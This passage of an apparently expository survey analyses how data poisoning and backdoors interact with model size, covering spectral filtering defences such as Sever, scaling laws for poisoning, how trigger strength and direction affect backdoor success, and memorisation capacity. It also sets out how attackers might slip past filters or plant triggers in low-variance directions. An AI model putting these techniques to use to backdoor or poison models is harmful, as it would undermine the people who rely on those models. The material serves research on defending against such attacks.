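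Lai and colleagues' own method takes the ordinary average in the half of the directions with the least variance, where the poisons can't have shifted it much. It then repeats this on the other half until one direction is left, where it takes the median. The error is about ε√log D, so going from a thousand parameters to a billion multiplies it by only 1.7.

### From averages to trained models

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, use Lai and colleagues' method inside gradient descent, so that every step follows a robust estimate of the gradient on the honest data. They tested it on linear regression with 10% of the data poisoned. The poisoned points had widely scattered features and labels of 0. They used 1,000 training points per parameter at every size, so the honest and poisoned data both grew in proportion to the model. Their method's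 error stayed flat as D increased, while the errors of five alternatives, including ordinary least squares and the Huber loss, grew. However, the attack was crude and untargeted, and nobody had tuned it against the new defence.

Filtering at every step is slow, so *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters only after training has finished. The algorithm trains a model in the ordinary way and computes the gradient of every example at the finished model. It then subtracts the average gradient from each one, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, deletes the examples farthest out in that direction, and retrains.

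Sever's guarantee doesn't require Gaussian data. If the honest gradients have variance of at most σ² in every direction, at every model that training might consider, then Sever returns a model where the true average honest gradient has length at most about σ√ε. This bound doesn't contain D. The weaker assumption makes the bound looser, because it scales with √ε instead of ε. At 1% poison, √ε is 0.1, while ε is 0.01. For convex losses, a small gradient means the model is close to the best one. For a neural network, it means only that training ended near a stationary point of the honest loss, where the loss could still be high.

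In an untargeted attack on a spam filter, 1% poison raised Sever's error from 3% to at most 7.3% across 96 settings of the attack. The worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The dataset had 5,116 features and only 4,137 training emails, so κ was about 1.2. On a drug-design dataset with 410 features, 3,084 training points and 10% poison, Sever had a squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 for the best alternative and 1.23 without poison. Neither test varied the size of the model or the clean data, so they show that filtering can work in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but not how its performance changes with D.

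### How much data the guarantees need

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) studies almost the same problem as Hoang, linear regression with Gaussian features that vary equally in all directions. The average of the vector yx, an example's label times its features, is the true parameter vector β, so filtering these vectors gives a first estimate of β. The algorithm then subtracts that estimate's predictions from the labels and filters again, which brings the error down to at most about σε log(1/ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the honest labels. If those labels have no noise, the bound is zero.

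The algorithm needs roughly D/ε² points, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 1% poison and 1.69 million parameters, that is 17 billion. Hoang's theorem requires about 150 billion honest points at the same size. So where his theorem shows that the geometric median and the clipped mean fail, another efficient algorithm recovers nearly the correct model from the same kind of data. The theorem describes a weakness of those two defences rather than a limit on high-dimensional linear regression.

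The figure D/ε² comes mostly from ordinary sampling error, not from poisoning. Even without an attacker, the average of N gradients has a random error of about √(D/N), which falls to ε only when N reaches D/ε². With less data, this error is larger than the damage that a good filter lets through.

The method fails more completely when D exceeds N. Honest data alone then have, by chance, a variance of about (1 + √κ)² in some direction. With 100 parameters per training point (κ = 100), that variance is 121 instead of 1, so step 3 of the filter would reject a clean dataset.

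Adding parameters also causes a loss of information that no algorithm can repair. Consider regression with D parameters, noise-free honest labels and more points than parameters. The true model fits all H honest points exactly. A rival model can fit the P poisons, but it generally fits at most D − 1 honest points, so the true model fits the most points if H is at least P + D. With more parameters than points, many models fit every point, honest and poisoned, so fit no longer distinguishes them. Every example has a zero gradient at any such model, so Sever has nothing to measure. The spam experiment avoided this because its training method also penalised large parameters, and some examples must keep a gradient to balance that penalty.

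The problem is harder when designers don't know the covariance of their features, and they rarely do. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart can learn it from roughly D²/ε² more unlabelled examples, which is 10¹⁶ for a million parameters and 1% poison. They also give evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better. Their lower bound covers statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. This includes all the recent robust methods that they know of. With substantially fewer than D² points, such algorithms must sometimes err by about σ√ε. If the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, it eventually falls short of D².

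*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap. Let r be the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. The paper's algorithm achieves an error of about σ√(εr) with roughly D/ε⁴ points, whereas the previous fast algorithm with that guarantee needed about D²/ε³. The new algorithm works only if εr is below a small constant. At 1% poison, D/ε⁴ is still 100 million points per parameter.

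Adil and colleagues find evidence that, when εr is large, efficient algorithms may need at least the smaller of Dε²r² and ε²D² points, up to logarithms, to do much better than predicting zero for every input. Model size can therefore matter again if the added parameters are for redundant features. Two nearly identical features have almost no variance in the direction that separates them, which makes r larger and the model harder to protect.

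### What filtering does to Hoang's attack

In Hoang's simplest attack, the poisons have ordinary features and labels from the target model α, so their gradient at α is zero. Under plain averaging, they only dilute the honest gradients there. With 1% poison, the average gradient at α is still 99% of the honest one, so training moves away from α. Given plenty of data, it ends at β + ε(α − β), where β is the true model and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 1% poison, that is 1% of the way from the true model to the target. Averaging isn't safe, since an attacker can choose a very distant α or use a single extreme point, but it handles this attack better than the geometric median does.

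A filter that examined the gradients at α would find nothing unusual. For Gaussian features, the honest gradients have a variance of 2‖α − β‖² along the line between the two models, and the gap between the poisons and the honest average adds only about 0.01‖α − β‖². The filter would therefore keep the poisons, but it doesn't need to detect them at α, because the average it returns points training away from α.

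Sever detects the poisons later in training. Ordinary training ends at a model 1% of the way from β to α. There, an honest example with features x has an error of 0.01(α − β)·x, and a poison with the same features has an error 99 times as large. Sever computes the gradients at this model, so the poisons stand out. It then repeatedly deletes examples and retrains, which brings the model closer to β. The poisons most likely to survive are those for which α and β give almost the same prediction, and they do little harm. If honest labels are noisy, an attacker can hide all the poisons by choosing an α close to β, but training then moves the model only 1% of that short distance.

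An attacker who wants training by plain averaging to stop at α has to cancel the honest gradients there. With 1% poison, each poison needs a gradient 99 times as long as the mean of the honest gradients. In a model with a million parameters, an individual honest gradient is about √D, or 1,000, times as long as that mean, so clipping at the length of a typical honest gradient would leave the poisons unchanged. But a spectral filter would find them, because they all point the same way and make the variance in that direction about 100 times that in any other.

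In Sever's spam experiments with 3% poison, the model classified some poisons correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero, which initially hid them from Sever. When Sever deleted other poisons and retrained, the model began to misclassify these, and their gradients became large. With two rounds of filtering, six of 48 attacks caused substantially higher errors, up to 13.5%. A third round reduced the error for all six to 7.4% or less.

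These calculations don't carry over directly to neural networks. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data commonly have a few directions with very large variance and many with little. Poisons aligned with one of the large directions can shift the average further before the variance looks abnormal, and some backdoors leave no spectral trace. The computation is also demanding, since the matrix of gradients for a billion parameters and a billion examples has 10¹⁸ entries.

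### When honest sources disagree

El-Mhamdi and co-authors have argued for years that large models are inherently hard to secure. Their 2018 paper *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* concerns rules that accept a gradient if it is close enough to the others. Honest gradients differ slightly in each of D coordinates, so they are about √D apart. An attacker can deviate by that much in a single coordinate and still be accepted. Spectral filtering largely answers this objection to distance-based rules, because many poisoned gradients that deviate in the same coordinate increase its variance.

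*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly, in Hoang's summary, that secure learning is impossible, especially when the data are heterogeneous and the dimension is high. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, a related theorem by El-Mhamdi's group shows that no rule can estimate the honest average with an error below a certain threshold, which increases with model size and with the differences between honest sources.

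A one-dimensional example shows the role of disagreement between sources. Suppose 99% of sources report values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 1% report 10. The correct average is 0.1 if the minority is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The data are identical in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. More generally, if honest sources have standard deviation σ and a fraction ε of sources may be malicious, an error of about σ√ε is unavoidable. Collecting more data from each source reduces random noise but not genuine disagreement.

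Whether this error grows with D depends on whether the honest sources' disagreements are correlated across parameters. Suppose the sources vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 parameters. If the differences are independent, the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, and the unavoidable error at 1% poison is about 0.1 at any size. If the sources instead differ mainly along one axis, such as a political position that affects all the parameters together, the standard deviation along that axis is about √10,000 = 100, and the unavoidable error is about 10. The theorems behind spectral filtering are consistent with the impossibility results because they assume a limit on the variance in every direction, and correlated disagreement exceeds that limit.

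That leaves an empirical question about how people's data differ. Opinions and writing styles tend to cluster, which favours El-Mhamdi's side for language models and recommendation systems. However, Hoang points out that the earlier theory doesn't establish that a large poisoned model is worse than a small model trained on the same data. It mostly shows that poisoning prevents training from reducing the gradient below a level proportional to √D.

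### Training by source

A designer who knows who supplied each example can limit each contributor's influence during training. Hoang describes a scheme that computes one average gradient per source and combines these averages with a robust rule. H and P then count honest and poisoning sources instead of data points, so an attacker gains nothing by posting a million times from one account.

Averaging also makes honest gradients more informative. Averaging n examples from one source preserves the part that points towards β, while the irrelevant parts largely cancel. As long as n is well below D, the share of the average's length in the correct direction is about √(n/D), compared with 1/√D for a single example. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples from each source, that share is 0.1 instead of 0.001. An attacker would then need about one poisoning source for every ten honest ones, whereas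 one poisoned example per 1,000 honest ones might have been enough without averaging.

Hoang therefore conjectures that the danger starts when D is around nH²/P², which is n times the earlier threshold. He couldn't prove it, because the step that controls chance variation doesn't carry over to averages. The estimate also assumes that honest sources all label data according to the same β. If they disagree, their gradients point towards different models however much data each source supplies, and Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that such disagreement makes the system more vulnerable. The scheme also needs protection against fake accounts, since an attacker with many accounts counts as many sources.

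### Turning gradient attacks into data

Much of the evidence for the pessimistic view comes from attacks that send false gradients directly, and someone who only contributes data can't do that. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that poisoned data can match such attacks when training is convex. They also attacked neural networks, but by altering the inputs to the last layer, which amounts to attacking a logistic regression.

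Bouaziz and colleagues brought whole networks down to chance accuracy with an attack that assumes the attacker knows the model's current weights, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule. The attacker can't see the honest examples in the current batch, but uses a separate sample of similar data to compute a harmful gradient at every step.

By their account, earlier attackers who planted their poison once, before training, had only slightly lowered the accuracy of neural networks. One earlier paper reported greater damage, but its attack needed at least 80% poison and was still less severe than gradient attacks. A system's risk therefore depends partly on whether an attacker can adjust the poison during training. A recommendation system that keeps learning from its users gives an attacker repeated chances to respond to the current model, although outsiders rarely know its weights. A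 language model trained on a fixed collection of web pages gives the attacker no such chance.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested two aggregation rules, the plain average and Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum averages the gradients closest to their neighbours. Because it selects them by distance, it has the weakness that El-Mhamdi and co-authors identified in 2018. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test a spectral filter, and an attacker who can craft new images at every step might be able to spread the poisons over enough directions to get past one.

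## What happens when parameters outnumber data points?

Spectral filtering needs far more data points than parameters, but many networks have more parameters than data points. In those networks, the damage from poisoning depends largely on how many clean examples affect each parameter. If only one or two do, a single poisoned example can outweigh them.

### How one poison captures a parameter

Halder and colleagues derived their two scaling laws for untargeted poisoning from a simplified linear regression, which they designed to help explain a fractional power law in their pre-training runs of language models. Each example has only one non-zero feature, picked at random from D features, so it carries information about only one parameter. Because honest labels have no noise, one honest example is enough to determine its parameter exactly.

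The size U of each honest example is heavy-tailed. It is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so one honest example in 100 is larger than 10 if q = 2, and only one in 10,000 if q = 4. Larger examples count for more in the fit.

Training estimates a parameter from the examples that share its feature. It divides the sum of feature times label by the sum of squared features, after truncating each example's contribution to either sum at a level τ. The attacker gives each poisoned example an ordinary feature and a label that is too high by a fixed fraction of τ, which keeps it within the limit. Raising τ therefore lets poisoned examples shift the estimate further, but lowering it distorts the estimate from clean data, because truncation sets in at different sizes in the two sums and so changes their ratio.

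Suppose every parameter should equal 0.5, τ is 10, all honest examples have size 1 and label 0.5, and each poison has label 5.5. A parameter with one honest example and one poison takes the value (0.5 + 5.5)/2 = 3, while a parameter with 100 honest examples and one poison takes a value of about 0.55.

Suppose a model with 100 such parameters is trained on one of two datasets, each about 1% poisoned. In the first, every parameter has one honest example, and one parameter also has a poisoned example. That parameter's squared error is 6.25, so the average over all 100 is 0.0625. In the second, every parameter has 100 honest examples and one poisoned example. Every parameter is slightly off, and the average squared error is 0.0025. The average error is therefore 25 times greater when honest data are scarce, even though the poison rate is the same.

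This difference produces the two scaling laws. Suppose first that κ stays fixed while the poison rate ε shrinks. The share of parameters that a poison hits is proportional to ε, and each hit causes a squared error proportional to τ². Honest examples exceed the limit with probability τ^(−q), and each one that does distorts its parameter by a roughly constant amount. With a and b as constants, the extra error is

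$$a\,\tau^{-q}+b\,\varepsilon\tau^{2}.$$

The best τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), and it leaves an extra error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

If honest data first become plentiful, every parameter averages over many honest and poisoned examples. The poisons then shift each parameter by an amount proportional to ετ, and truncation shifts it by an amount proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). Squaring comes last:

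$$\left(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\,\varepsilon\tau\right)^{2}.$$

Here the best τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q), and the extra error is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The table gives both laws at 1% poison, ignoring constants.

| q | Fixed κ | Ample data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

The order reverses when q is below √5 − 1, or about 1.24. Extreme uncorrupted examples are then so common that truncation removes a large part of the signal from every average, even when data are plentiful.

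Heavy tails are only part of the explanation, because scarce data alone can make a small amount of poison much more harmful. Halder and colleagues also prove that the extra error on clean data is generally proportional to ε² if the training loss depends smoothly on ε and has a well-defined minimum. As q grows and extremes disappear, the ample-data law approaches ε², but the fixed-κ law approaches ε.

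### What adding parameters does in this model

The interpolation threshold at κ = 1 has no special role in these laws. In the model's equations, when κ is well below 1, the error from poison is proportional to τ²ε(κ + ε). Data are therefore ample when ε is well above κ and scarce when it is well below. A model with 100 data points per parameter (κ = 0.01) has ample data at 5% poison but scarce data at 0.1%. In simulations with q = 2, Halder and colleagues found that the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as κ increased.

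If a designer misjudges the regime and uses the truncation level suited to ample data when data is scarce, the extra error is proportional to ε^(1−2/q), where ε is the poison rate. For q = 2 the exponent is zero, so lowering the poison rate would not reduce the extra error.

If the designer adds parameters without changing the data, the exponent stays the same but the constants change. The table shows the results for q = 4 and very small ε, calculated from the paper's formulas.

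| κ | Parameters with no examples | Extra error, relative to κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.16 |

Adding parameters first increases the damage from poisoning and then reduces it. Each poisoned point can control at most one parameter, so when parameters far outnumber data points, the poison affects only a small part of the model. The clean data also affect only a small part. With ten parameters per data point (κ = 10), training leaves 90% of the parameters at zero, and the model predicts badly with or without poison.

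If the amount of clean data grows in proportion to the model and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, κ is constant and ε falls. Tenfold growth then cuts the extra error by a factor of 4.6 for q = 4, or 3.2 for q = 2. If the number of poisoned examples also grows in proportion, the extra error doesn't change.

The model's main simplification is that each example affects only one parameter, so honest examples with different features can't support one another. This is an extreme version of the near-perpendicular gradients behind the earlier √H estimate. Real examples usually have many non-zero features, a case Halder and colleagues identify as an open problem.

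### How scarce data affect a backdoor

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, solved a similar problem for backdoors. Their data have D independent features of variance 1 and labels of +1 or −1 that are unrelated to the features. The attacker takes examples labelled −1 that make up a share ε of the whole dataset, changes their labels to +1, and adds a trigger to their features. The trigger is a vector of length s in a fixed direction. Training uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large parameters.

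The attack succeeds on a new triggered input if the model gives it a positive score, which happens half the time without poisoning. As the penalty goes to zero and with κ below 1, the trigger raises the average score to

$$\frac{\varepsilon s^2}{1+\varepsilon s^2}.$$

The formula doesn't contain κ. The random variation around that average does depend on κ, and has a variance of roughly κ/(1 − κ). (The 2025 paper prints twice this average, which would give a strongly triggered input a score near 2 although its label is 1. A later formula by Flynn and colleagues agrees with the value here.)

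When κ is greater than 1, the same calculation gives an average score of εs²/(κ + εs²) and a variance of about 1/(κ − 1). The table uses these formulas for a fixed dataset with 1% poison. In the middle column, the trigger always has length 5. In the right-hand column, the attacker changes the same share of the features by the same amount at every model size, so the trigger's length grows with √D.

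| κ | Attack success, s = 5 | Attack success, s = 5√κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 53% | 73% |
| 100 | 51% | 98% |

Increasing the model's size has opposite effects for the two attackers. A trigger of fixed length is first outweighed by noise and then becomes a negligible part of a very long feature vector. If the trigger grows with the model, its effect on the average score stays at 0.2 throughout the overparameterised range while the noise falls, which makes the backdoor more reliable. The same fall in noise produces the second descent in double descent.

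In a linear model, every new parameter needs a new feature. A wider neural network can receive the same image as a narrow one, but a small patch on that image may change many of the wider network's hidden features. The right-hand column could therefore be the better guide to wide networks. However, the calculation assumes independent features, and hidden features computed from the same image are not independent.

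### Why stronger triggers can fail

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) adds a real difference between the classes. Clean examples come from a Gaussian mixture, two clouds of points with the same shape and opposite centres, μ and −μ. The attacker again adds a trigger to some examples from one class and flips their labels. Training minimises a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, plus a penalty. The analysis lets D and N grow together with κ fixed.

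The attacker chooses the trigger's strength s in the training data, but circumstances limit how strong the trigger can be when the model is in use. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, can only be so big. The attack's success therefore depends on how much weight the trained model places on the trigger's direction.

That weight peaks at a finite s. In the simplest case, training uses squared loss with almost no penalty, the features have variance 1, the centres are one unit from the midpoint and κ is below 1. The formula of Flynn and colleagues then gives an average weight of

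$$\frac{\varepsilon(3-2\varepsilon)\,s}{2+\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)\,s^2}.$$

With 5% poison, the weight is 0.07 when the trigger's training strength s is 1, peaks at 0.16 near s = 4.5 and falls back to 0.07 at s = 20. The model multiplies the weight by the trigger's strength, so if the trigger is very strong in training, a small weight is enough to fit the false label. A trigger of ordinary strength then has little effect when the model is in use. The best training strength for the attacker is about 1/√ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data, or 10 for 1% poison.

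Flynn and colleagues plot theoretical curves for κ = 0.20, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.10. On both sides of the interpolation threshold at κ = 1, the weight on the trigger rises, peaks and declines as the training trigger's strength, s, increases, while the weight on the real class difference keeps rising. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't remove the backdoor or change how it behaves. But κ = 1.10 is only just past the threshold. At κ = 10, in the same simple case with 5% poison, their squared-loss formula gives a peak trigger weight of only 0.04, at a strength of about 14. So if the data stay fixed and the new features are independent, a heavily overparameterised model needs a stronger training trigger and learns less from it.

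Accuracy on clean inputs also rises with s. With unlimited data, shrinking the weight on the real class difference would hardly matter, because the model's output would shrink without changing sign. With limited data, the parameters also contain random errors in all D directions. Flynn and colleagues call the resulting variation, which is proportional to κ, a noise floor. When poison shrinks the real signal, more predictions fall on the wrong side of zero.

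In the simple case again, flipping the labels of 5% of the training examples without adding a trigger lowers clean accuracy from 83.9% to 83.8% at κ = 0.01, and from 71.8% to 69.3% at κ = 0.5. If the attacker also adds a very strong trigger to the mislabelled examples, clean accuracy at κ = 0.5 recovers to 71.6%. The trigger provides a separate way to fit the false labels, as the second feature did in the opening example with three points.

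Flynn and colleagues tested these effects on images of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 5% poison. They trained logistic regression on about 9,600 images with 3,072 pixel values each, so κ was about 0.32. In their theoretical breakdown for this dataset, the noise floor accounts for about 20% of the variance in the model's scores, and the trigger for less than 0.5%. They found the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success in ResNet-18, a standard image network. Neither experiment varied the number of parameters.

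Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for squared loss, a trigger works best in the direction where the honest data vary least. Honest examples provide little evidence about the weight in that direction, so poisoned examples can set it easily. In one of their synthetic examples, with 20% poison and κ = 0.06, the formula gives a peak weight of about 0.32 when the variance along the trigger is 0.2, and about 0.18 when it is 1.8. ResNet-18 was also most vulnerable to triggers in low-variance directions.

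Redundant features make filtering harder, and they also help backdoors. An attacker can use the difference between two near-copies of a feature as a trigger, because that difference is almost always close to zero in clean data. The poisoned points stand out if the defender first rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, but an overparameterised model has too little data to estimate those variances.

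### The case for extra parameters

Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits every wrong label and still predicts well on new data.

Suppose a linear model is trained on 1,000 points, with a few strong features that carry the honest pattern and a million weak, independent features unrelated to it. Of all the weights that fit every label, gradient descent starting from zero finds those with the smallest sum of squares. If the weak features are weak enough, the strong ones get almost the same weights as in an ordinary regression without the weak features. The weak features fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained.

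Suppose ten of the labels are wrong by 10 units each, in random directions. Their squared errors add up to 1,000. The weak features fit these errors by spreading them over a million parameters, which adds a random error to the prediction on a new input. This error has a variance of about 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001, so its typical size is 0.03. With 100 times as many weak features, it would be 0.003. The model memorises all ten false labels with almost no loss of accuracy, and the loss shrinks further as the model grows.

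But an attacker doesn't have to choose errors at random. Hoang's simplest attack still moves the strong features' weights about 1% of the way towards its target model when 1% of the data is poisoned. The million weak features don't undo this shift, because they only fit what the strong features leave over. So extra parameters protect the honest pattern if they distinguish the poisons from the honest examples before the strong features have adjusted to both, which independent weak features don't do.

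Memorised labels also make the model vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. In the example above, an attacker who knows the parameters can move an input's weak features in the direction where the ten memorised errors add up. Moving them by about 3% of their typical length changes the prediction by 1 unit, and that percentage stays the same however many weak features the designer adds. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed that fitting mislabelled points can leave a classifier's ordinary accuracy high while making it vulnerable to such changes.

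### Stopping before the model memorises

Designers can also stop training before the model has fitted the false labels. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which many examples agree or the features are large. In the example with a million weak features, if a strong feature has variance 1 and the weak features have a total variance of 10, the learning speed is about 1 for the strong feature. For a false label that only the weak features can explain, it is 10/1,000 = 0.01, because no other example shares those features.

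After five units of training time, the model has learned 1 − e^(−5), or over 99%, of the honest pattern, but only about 5% of each isolated false label. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They assumed that the inputs form clusters whose members mostly have the correct label. Under this assumption, the network fits the correct labels early in training and largely ignores the false ones.

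Early stopping protects less well against a backdoor, because all the poisoned examples share a trigger. With 1% poison and a trigger of strength 5 that never occurs in honest data, the learning speed along the trigger is εs² = 0.25. After the same five units of time, the model has learned about 71% of the planted behaviour. Stopping at two units would reduce this to about 39%, but the model would have learned only about 86% of the honest pattern.

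Granziol and Flynn found that training settings can strongly affect a backdoor's success even when the model's size doesn't change. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poison. The backdoor worked on 77% of triggered images at a learning rate of 0.03, but on only about 2% at 0.01. The lower rate delayed the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 85%. It gave little protection at 1% poison, where the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered images at either rate.

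### Guarantees for networks of limited width

Some theorems about neural networks become simpler as width, the number of units in a layer, goes to infinity. Training then changes each hidden feature very little, and the network behaves much like a linear model with a fixed set of features. Real networks have finite width, so applying these theorems to them requires proving how wide a network must be for the approximation to hold.

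*Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) proves a guarantee against poisoning for two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one or a few examples at a time. The guarantee requires the network's width to be between a lower and an upper limit, and the upper limit depends on the data distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't support making a network as wide as possible. It also doesn't show that a wider network fails, because a network outside the limits could still be robust for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

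*Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) avoids the infinite-width limit. For each example, the attacker shifts the honest label with a certain probability and by at most a fixed amount. Training draws fresh examples at every step and uses a modified update instead of the true gradient. All the hidden units share one set of trainable weights, so making the network wider doesn't add trainable parameters.

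Karmakar and colleagues' guarantee depends on the number of inputs. For a single unit with D Gaussian inputs of standard deviation σ, it requires σ to be greater than about ε√D, where ε is the probability of an attack. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the guarantee covers fewer than about 10,000 inputs. They conclude that learning remains provably safe with more inputs if the variance of the data grows appropriately with the number of inputs.

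The factor √D appears because the proof bounds each false label's effect by the full length of the example's feature vector. This bound is very loose when the attacker can't choose the features. In ordinary linear regression with plentiful Gaussian data, shifting each label by at most θ with probability ε can move the parameter vector by at most about 0.8εθ/σ, regardless of D, because most of the effects point in unrelated directions and cancel out.

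### Robustness to altered inputs

Other theorems do favour large models, but they concern attacks that make a small change to an input when the model is already in use and leave the training data alone.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than just to fit it. In a smooth fit, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extended the law to classifiers, whose output jumps from one class to another. It measures stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer.

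Suppose each input has m values and a typical length of about 1. If a classifier fits noisy training labels better than any classifier in its class could predict fresh ones, their bound on its stability is, ignoring constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{Nm}}=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}.$$

The result applies when the number of parameters, D, is at least the number of training points, N, and the input dimension, m, is large. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way, as Gaussian data are. For CIFAR-10 images, m is 3,072, so the formula gives a distance of about 0.02 when D equals N (κ = 1), and a change that small is enough to alter a typical answer. For a distance of about 1, the model needs roughly N × m parameters, or 154 million for 50,000 training images. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more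 stable.

The bound gives the number of parameters a model needs to be stable if it fits the noise. A small model that doesn't fit the false labels can be stable with far fewer parameters, and a designer who suspects poisoning would usually prefer that outcome. Having N × m parameters doesn't guarantee stability, because training may still produce an unstable fit.

Stability can even help a poisoner. Suppose a large model has memorised a poisoned picture of a stop sign with the label "speed limit". If the model's answer changes within a distance of 0.02 from that picture, only near-copies get the false label, but if the answer stays the same up to a distance of 1, many other pictures get it too.

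## Does spare capacity make backdoors possible?

A backdoor is a broader exception than a single memorised mislabelled stop sign, because it covers every input carrying the trigger. The model must learn this exception as well as the rule it learns from clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe this as learning two classifiers in one, where one gives the right answers on ordinary inputs and the other gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. An attack can therefore succeed only if the model class, meaning the set of classifiers that training could return, contains a classifier that does both.

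### Measuring the spare room

Manoj and Blum consider two-class problems where some classifier h* in the model class labels every honest input correctly. The attacker knows h* and the distribution of honest inputs. The attacker takes P random examples of one class, applies a trigger, labels them as the other class and adds them to the honest data. The trigger must leave the true label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. Training uses no defense and returns whichever classifier makes the fewest errors on the training set.

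The model class can memorise k irrelevant sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k on top of h* if the sets don't overlap and if, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, it contains a classifier ĥ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\ \text{honest}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest such k, the maximum number of groups of inputs that the model could label in any way without making a mistake on honest data. To study backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only the groups that a trigger can produce, such as all stop signs with a certain sticker.

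They prove that a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity on these groups is at least one. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

Spare capacity is enough to make a backdoor possible. If the model class can memorise the triggered inputs, some classifier fits the whole poisoned training set, so training finds a perfect fit. With enough honest examples and enough poisons, that fit is right on nearly all honest inputs and gives the attacker's answer on nearly all triggered ones. Spare capacity is also necessary for an attack that works however much honest data the designer collects. Under such an attack, honest inputs can never resemble triggered ones. If they did, the extra data would expose the classifier's mistakes on them. The triggered inputs are therefore an irrelevant set that the model has memorised, so the capacity is at least one.

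A number of poisons proportional to (V + ln(1/δ))/η is enough for the attack to succeed, where V is the model's VC dimension, δ is the chance that the attack fails, and η is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the backdoor. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a model class can label in every possible way. The required number doesn't depend on how many clean examples there are, so the poison rate can be arbitrarily small. V usually grows with model size, so the formula usually gives a higher number for larger models, but that number is only an upper bound, and a large model may need far fewer poisons.

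### Why the parameter count doesn't settle it

Memorisation capacity never exceeds the VC dimension. If a model can give k separate groups any combination of labels, it can do the same for k points, one from each group. But capacity can be far below that limit, because it also depends on the honest data.

For example, a linear classifier with ten features has ten weights and answers +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose honest inputs use only the first four features, and their correct scores lie between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1. The other six features are always zero, so their weights don't affect honest inputs. An attacker whose trigger sets the fifth feature to 1 can give that feature a weight of 6, which raises a score of −3 to +3 and so moves every triggered input to +1. A weight of −6 would move them all to −1. The same works for each of the six unused features,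 so the capacity is at least six. The earlier three-point example, in which a second feature absorbed the false label, was a regression version of this with one unused feature.

Suppose instead that the honest inputs fill all ten dimensions around the origin. In two dimensions, the inputs would fill a disc, and a line through its centre would separate the classes. Tilting the line by one degree would misclassify two wedges that make up about 0.6% of the disc. No other line agrees with the true one everywhere, so the model has no spare capacity for a second classifier.

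| Features and weights | Where honest inputs vary | VC dimension | Memorisation capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 dimensions | 10 | at least 6 |
| 10 | all 10 dimensions | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4 dimensions | 1,000 | at least 996 |
| 1,000 | all 1,000 dimensions | 1,000 | 0 |

Extra parameters create room for a backdoor when they belong to features that honest data don't use. More unused features also make a random trigger overlap less with honest data. If honest inputs occupy s of D dimensions, the part of a random length-1 trigger that lies within those dimensions has a length of about √(s/D). For s = 100, that is 0.32 when D is one thousand and 0.01 when D is one million. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works once D is large enough, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the honest data use.

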